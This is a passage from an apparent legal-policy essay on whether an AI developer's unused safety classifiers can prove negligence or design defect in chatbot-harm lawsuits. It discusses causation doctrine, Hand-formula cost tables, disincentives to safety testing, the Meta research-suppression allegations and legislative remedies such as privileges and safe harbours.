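A classifier raises a different problem, because it might not count as part of the product. Ramakrishnan imagines a monitoring model that runs separately from a developer's other models, reviews their output and never sends its conclusions back to them. He thinks it would be strained to call this monitor part of a product that the developer has sold, so anyone injured by its failure might have only a negligence claim. He says much the same about human reviewers. By this reasoning, a filter that blocks a reply or inserts a helpline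 number is probably part of the chatbot, but one that only alerts staff may not be.

Programmers divide a system into components so that they can work on one without knowing how the others operate. Selbst and colleagues argue that these divisions also carry assumptions about who is responsible for what, and that courts should examine those assumptions rather than simply accept them. A developer may have good technical reasons for running its monitor separately, but those reasons do not justify excusing it from product liability.

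Claimants can usually also sue for negligence, but that claim may fail if the design claim does. Ramakrishnan cites *Lambert v. General Motors*, in which a California appeal court held that a jury could not find a Chevrolet Blazer's design sound and also find that General Motors had designed it negligently. A family would be wise to include evidence about testing and staffing in its negligence claim, so that the claim does not depend entirely on the classifier's design.

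Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every kind of AI or every kind of harm. They also think courts can often apply the reasonableness or design-defect standard without knowing how a model reached its output. According to Leake and Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the proposed AI LEAD Act keeps the reasonable alternative design test but adds another ground for liability. The Act also refers to the "development or process used to produce" a system, where product law traditionally refers to manufacturing. That wording might make it easier to challenge poor testing in a product claim.

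Ramakrishnan suggests that if a chatbot plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the jury should be able to infer negligence from the malfunction alone, without proof of an alternative design. Claimants would then need evidence of an unused detector mainly when the chatbot's replies were unremarkable and the complaint is that the company failed to notice the danger.

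Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite, for which people must pay if they hurt someone, however careful they were. But this rule, called strict liability, applies to uncommon activities that can create large risks even when people take care. Evidence that an available classifier would have removed most of the danger therefore counts against applying strict liability.

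### Would this flag have changed this outcome?

Outside strict liability of that kind, the family must prove that the missing safeguard made a difference. Proof that their son used the chatbot and then died is not enough. Ramakrishnan explains that in negligence, the careless aspect of the company's conduct must have caused the injury, not just its conduct as a whole.

Suppose there was a 90% chance that the detector would have flagged him, an 80% chance that the flag would have put him in touch with a counsellor in time, and a 60% chance that the counsellor would have saved him. These invented figures give him a 43% chance of being saved. A safeguard that saves 43 of every 100 people in his position is valuable, and it fits the part of the Texas definition about significantly reducing the risk. But his family would lose under the ordinary standard of proof because he would probably have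 died even with the detector, and every other family with the same odds would lose for the same reason.

Evidence about him could change the odds. If the company's logs show that his messages scored above the threshold, the chance of a flag becomes 100% and the overall chance rises to 48%. If the flags continued for months, the company would have had several opportunities to help, which could raise the overall chance well above half. But if he had already ignored many helpline numbers, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, the chance that another would have saved him is small. If the family says the company should have called the police, they also need evidence of what officers would have done. Defence lawyers writing for Mondaq expect companies to blame earlier mental illness and other stresses. They compare these disputes to tobacco and drug cases, where evidence that a product was risky did not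 prove that it had injured a particular person.

Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. Ramakrishnan gives examples in response to another of Weil's arguments, that claimants will struggle to connect an injury to the developer's carelessness because AI models are so opaque. When a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the injured person would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

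In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to go back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove a search would have saved the sailor, but the court still ordered full damages.

*Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may be the most useful precedent for a case about a missing detector. A father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that California required when there was no lifeguard. The state's Supreme Court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard could have testified about what happened. A chatbot company could reply that it broke no such law and that its logs record every message. But nobody can tell from the logs whether a counsellor would have saved the user, which is what his family can't prove.

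An unused tool could also help the family indirectly. Ramakrishnan observes that judges tend to give claimants some leeway on causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, partly because juries usually decide both questions in a single verdict. Jurors would probably think the firm very careless if it had a detector and used it only to protect advertisers. They might then overlook a gap in the evidence on causation, even though the detector doesn't fill it.

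### When the harm is rare but enormous

A detector for people seeking help with a biological weapon has an even worse problem with false positives, because such people are much rarer than suicidal users. But the possible harm is so large that an expensive tool may still be worth its cost. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer chooses among three safety programmes to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The last column shows that damage multiplied by its probability.

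| Safety programme | Total cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2% | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million |

Under the Hand formula, the developer should choose the comprehensive programme. It costs $150 million more than the advanced one but reduces the expected harm by $800 million.

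In a real case, nobody would know these probabilities. Spending the extra $150 million makes sense if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.075 percentage points. The reduction in the example is 0.4 points, but if it were only 0.05, the formula would not require the comprehensive programme. Probably no test could distinguish between those reductions for an event that has never happened. Even a catastrophe would not show whether the risk had been 1% or 0.1%, though jurors might assume it had always been likely.

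A capability that the developer already has for commercial reasons can lower the reduction in probability that the claimant has to prove. Suppose the developer already runs many of the necessary classifiers to stop rivals from copying its model, so that upgrading from the advanced programme to the comprehensive one would cost $30 million instead of $150 million. The claimant would then have to prove a reduction of only 0.015 points. The claimant would still need evidence of how likely the catastrophe was, such as the developer's own risk assessments, because the classifiers don't show that. The claimant would also have to address the possibility that an attacker refused by one chatbot would have got the same help from another.

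Ramakrishnan assumes that the developer in this example has only $5 billion in assets, so it could never pay for the whole catastrophe. He argues that a negligence rule would then encourage more care than strict liability, because a careful developer might owe nothing. But on his figures, a purely self-interested developer would not choose the comprehensive programme under either rule. With the basic programme, it has a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, and it would not spend another $190 million to avoid that. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone cannot ensure enough care against harms this large, and calls for regulation before they occur.

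## Does using capability as evidence discourage firms from building or disclosing safety tools?

Liability may also make developers less willing to look for danger. Ramakrishnan points out that injured people can use a company's own evidence of a risk to help prove causation and to show that the company knew about the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Under the argument from commercial capability, a working detector can also help prove that a safeguard was feasible, so a company might prefer not to build one, test how well it works, or tell anyone about it.

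This worry is much weaker for tools that make money. Suppose the lyrics scanner saves the chatbot company $50 million a year in copyright claims but adds $5 million a year to what it expects to pay injured users. The company will still build the scanner. But it may stop its engineers from trying the same technology on messages about suicide, because that experiment would earn nothing and could give the family the evidence they lack that the technology also works for detecting people in danger. Any deterrent effect should therefore fall mainly on safety research.

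### When it pays not to test

Suppose the company expects to pay injured users $10 million a year. It could test a suicide detector, which it thinks is equally likely to turn out to cost $4 million or $13 million a year to run. In either case, using the detector would cut the payments to $3 million. But if the company tests the detector and then shelves it, claimants can use the test against the company, and the payments rise to $15 million. The table shows the total yearly cost of each choice, using these invented figures and ignoring the cost of the test.

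| The company's choice | If the detector is cheap | If it is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Never test | $10 million | $10 million |
| Test and use it | $7 million | $16 million |
| Test and shelve it | $15 million | $15 million |

If the company tested, it would use a cheap detector and shelve an expensive one, at an average cost of $11 million. Never testing costs $10 million, so a company that cares only about money will not test. If a shelved detector added nothing to its liability, testing would cost $8.5 million on average, and the company would test. In this example, the rule that lets claimants use a shelved detector as evidence also keeps the company from discovering a cheap one that it would have used.

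The company would still test if it thought the chance of a cheap detector was above 62.5%. Companies also have motives besides money, though Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unwise to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

### A tax on innovators

In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) make a related argument about custom, meaning what an industry or profession usually does. They argue that courts rely on it too heavily when judging negligence, product design and medical treatment, and that this "taxes innovators".

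In Parchomovsky and Stein's main example, a doctor called Jane invents a way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. Her method permanently damages the spines of 2% of patients, while the customary method injures 5% and costs the same. Among 1,000 patients, Jane's method would injure 20 and the customary method 50. Yet Jane might have to compensate all 20, while doctors who followed custom might owe nothing to the 50 they injured.

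The first chatbot company to run a suicide detector could be in Jane's position. If the detector misses one person in ten, their families may sue the company, while rivals with no detector argue that they followed common practice. That defence could fail, because Hand refused in *The T.J. Hooper* to let an industry set its own standard of care, but it may still influence a jury.

Parchomovsky and Stein criticised the use of custom as a legal standard, and their theory only partly fits the use of capability as evidence. They expect some innovators to finish an invention, and even patent it, because liability begins only when they sell it. Evidence of capability can make a prototype legally risky before anyone sells it, so it could discourage work at an earlier stage than they considered. But one reform they propose would replace custom with a comparison of costs and benefits. An existing tool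 would matter more under that reform because it lowers the cost of taking a precaution.

### What experiments on repairs found

Rule 407 rests partly on the same fear, that companies will not make a product safer if claimants can use the improvement against them. Whether companies behave this way is uncertain. Harvard Wiki's *The Exploding Pinto*, an undated teaching text, notes that there are no data on whether the assumption holds for individuals, such as a homeowner deciding whether to put a barrier on an icy roof. The text considers it equally plausible that most people have never heard of the rule, but concedes that critics have no data either. Large companies have lawyers who know the rule well, so homeowners' ignorance of it is weak evidence of how companies behave.

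The evidence about jurors is better. *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two experiments that Chao ran with a student, Kylie Santos. More than 1,700 mock jurors watched short videos of a trial about either a fall on a steep staircase or a snowboarding injury. Some learned that the defendant had later redesigned the staircase or the snowboard.

That information helped the claimant win more often in both experiments. But in the snowboard case, it also reduced average damages from $310,000 to $259,000 and raised the share of fault assigned to the claimant (contributory negligence) from 31% to 46%. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the resulting fall in what the claimant would receive was. The averages imply a drop from roughly $214,000 to $140,000. On those figures, evidence of the redesign would cost the manufacturer more overall only if it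 made the claimant at least 1.5 times as likely to win. Chao did not find the same effect in the staircase case.

Chao suspects that redesigning the snowboard made the manufacturer look less blameworthy. A company that had a safety tool and didn't use it would probably look more blameworthy, so the result is reassuring mainly for companies that use their tools. The experiments also measured verdicts, not what companies spend on safety.

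### Meta's researchers

There is more direct evidence that legal risk can change a company's research, but it concerns research into harm rather than tools for preventing it. In September 2025, six whistleblowers sent disclosures about Meta to Congress and two federal regulators. According to *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* (2025), published by Whistleblower Aid, which represents them, they said Meta had deleted or doctored research showing that children encountered grooming, sexual harassment and violence in its virtual reality and other products. They also said Meta had told researchers to stop asking about harm.

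Meta's legal staff reportedly refused some studies partly to avoid "actual knowledge" of children using the platform, according to a letter from senators quoted in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Senator Blackburn's office). *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports the related claim that the lawyers wanted to "establish plausible deniability".

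Meta denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Dani Lever, said the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples into a "predetermined and false narrative". She said Meta had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, on social issues including youth safety (The Verge, 2025). That total doesn't show which studies the lawyers refused or changed.

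In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a consumer protection case in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, Judge Yvonne Williams read four internal Meta documents from 2022 and 2023. In two of them, Meta's researchers passed on its lawyers' advice to remove findings about what Meta knew of teenagers' vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk.

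In October 2025 Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Communications between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but not when a client seeks advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought advice for such a purpose, but did not decide whether it had. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings.

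Two California courts considered the same documents and kept them confidential, as the *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026), which supports Meta, explains. One court found that no evidence had been irreversibly altered, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's highest court declined to overturn Williams's order, but it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, 2026).

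The courts disagreed about confidentiality, not about the messages' contents, which Meta did not challenge before Williams. The messages are fairly strong evidence that lawsuits influenced research at a company that already faced many of them, but weaker evidence about safety tools. The alleged refusal to study child users concerned a law that depends on what a company actually knows, which gives companies more reason to stay ignorant than a feasibility test does. Under the Texas statute, a company that never tested a detector can still lose if the knowledge to build one was "reasonably achievable".

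Frances Haugen, who leaked Meta's internal research in 2021, comes closer to the argument from capability. In Michigan Public's *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?* (2026), she says that Meta weighed many ways of building its products and repeatedly chose profit over safety. If jurors hold such comparisons against a company, the stakes are high enough that its lawyers may advise designers not to write the safer options down. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, expects records of warnings, testing and product decisions to influence verdicts against AI companies too.

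### Have AI developers become more secretive?

Ramakrishnan argues from AI developers' incentives and from experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products. Some developers' publications suggest that the discouraging effect is not overwhelming. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning two months after the Raines sued, and Google DeepMind's researchers have published their probes' miss rates, including some very high ones. OpenAI also cited evasion and stigma, not lawsuits, when it explained in August 2024 why it was holding back its text watermark. That is weaker evidence, because neither Megan Garcia nor the Raines had sued yet. These examples don't rule the effect out, because outsiders cannot see what research a company decided not to do.

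Testing can also help a company in court. In its answer to the Raines' complaint, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on users' mental health, and that the model passed, as its published scorecard showed. The Raines' lawyers also rely on OpenAI's published tests, because the model did much worse in them when a conversation continued over several messages. A company deciding whether to publish its tests has to expect that both sides may use them.

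### The risks of not looking

If a company avoids testing, a jury may treat that as negligence. In the earlier example, if jurors' disapproval raised the cost of never testing from $10 million to $12 million, the company would save money by testing. But the family would still have to prove that a test would have prevented the injury, for example by leading the company to delay the release or add a safeguard. That is hard to prove when nobody ran the test, so not testing still gives the company some protection from liability.

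Even if a firm doesn't build or disclose safety tools, claimants can also use tools that others have built as evidence against it. Ryobi lost to Carlos Osorio in a case that relied on a safety device built by an independent inventor. Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Goodfire have all published work on probes, so a rival gains little by refusing to study them. But if the few companies with the most capable models all stopped publishing, claimants would have to rely on outsiders with less access and smaller models.

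Using a safety tool properly should reduce a company's liability because fewer people get hurt and the company has evidence to show a jury. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to record their test results, which it calls "a crucial defense". Ramakrishnan adds that under a negligence rule, a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice will give them some protection.

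A company may run the greatest legal risk if it builds a safety tool but rarely acts on the results. If it scores every message for self-harm and does little with the scores, as the Raines accuse OpenAI of doing, it creates a dated record of the warnings it ignored.

### What each remedy would change

Legislators could respond in several ways, and the table uses the same invented figures to show how the results might differ. It assumes that a privilege would keep the test out of evidence, that a safe harbour would end liability for companies that use the detector, and that compulsory disclosure would raise the cost of shelving the detector to $18 million.

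| Remedy | Does the company test? | Would it use a cheap detector? | Would it use an expensive one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Privilege for internal tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe harbour for companies that use the detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosure of any test results | No | No | No |
| Mandatory testing and disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |

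Disclosure fails on its own because a company can avoid it by having nothing to disclose.

Some places already have a limited privilege. Massachusetts excludes the results of a defendant's own investigation into an accident's causes, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. The treatise section *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* explains that courts generally do not treat such investigations as protected repairs under Rule 407. Neither rule was written for research done before anyone was hurt. A privilege covering that research would encourage frank testing, but it would also hide the documents that best show whether a detector could have saved the family's son.

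Legislators could instead protect only the reviewers' opinions, leaving the tool and its error rates available to claimants. One of the California courts made a similar distinction in Meta's case. It kept the lawyers' advice confidential but let the other side comment on the research and on the fact that Meta had not published it.

A safe harbour does best in the table, but under it the people whom the detector misses could no longer recover any damages. Companies already have part of this protection. According to a reader's reply on Hyperdimensional, a newsletter about AI policy, they can cite compliance with industry standards as evidence of care, though they do not win automatically.

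YouTube's copyright safe harbour did not depend on searching for infringement, but a safe harbour for AI developers would have to require them to use the detector and keep testing it. If that safe harbour covered only detectors on an official list, a company with a better unlisted one would be in the same position as Jane.

Ramakrishnan would rather penalise ignorance, and suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that wrongfully injures someone and either took no reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or had not hired competent independent evaluators. For catastrophes, he also suggests penalties for leaving out a specific safeguard that at least one comparable developer used, if that safeguard would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. This second proposal resembles Parchomovsky and Stein's other proposed reform, which would give innovations the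 legal status of custom. The first company to adopt a safeguard would then create a legal risk for competitors that did not follow, rather than for itself.

He doubts that such penalties would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, with independent parties checking their work before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require some disclosure from the largest developers, but they focus on catastrophes. For a danger like suicide, a testing law would also have to specify the kind of test. Otherwise, a developer could test only single messages, which GPT-4o handled well, and miss the failures that appear in longer conversations.
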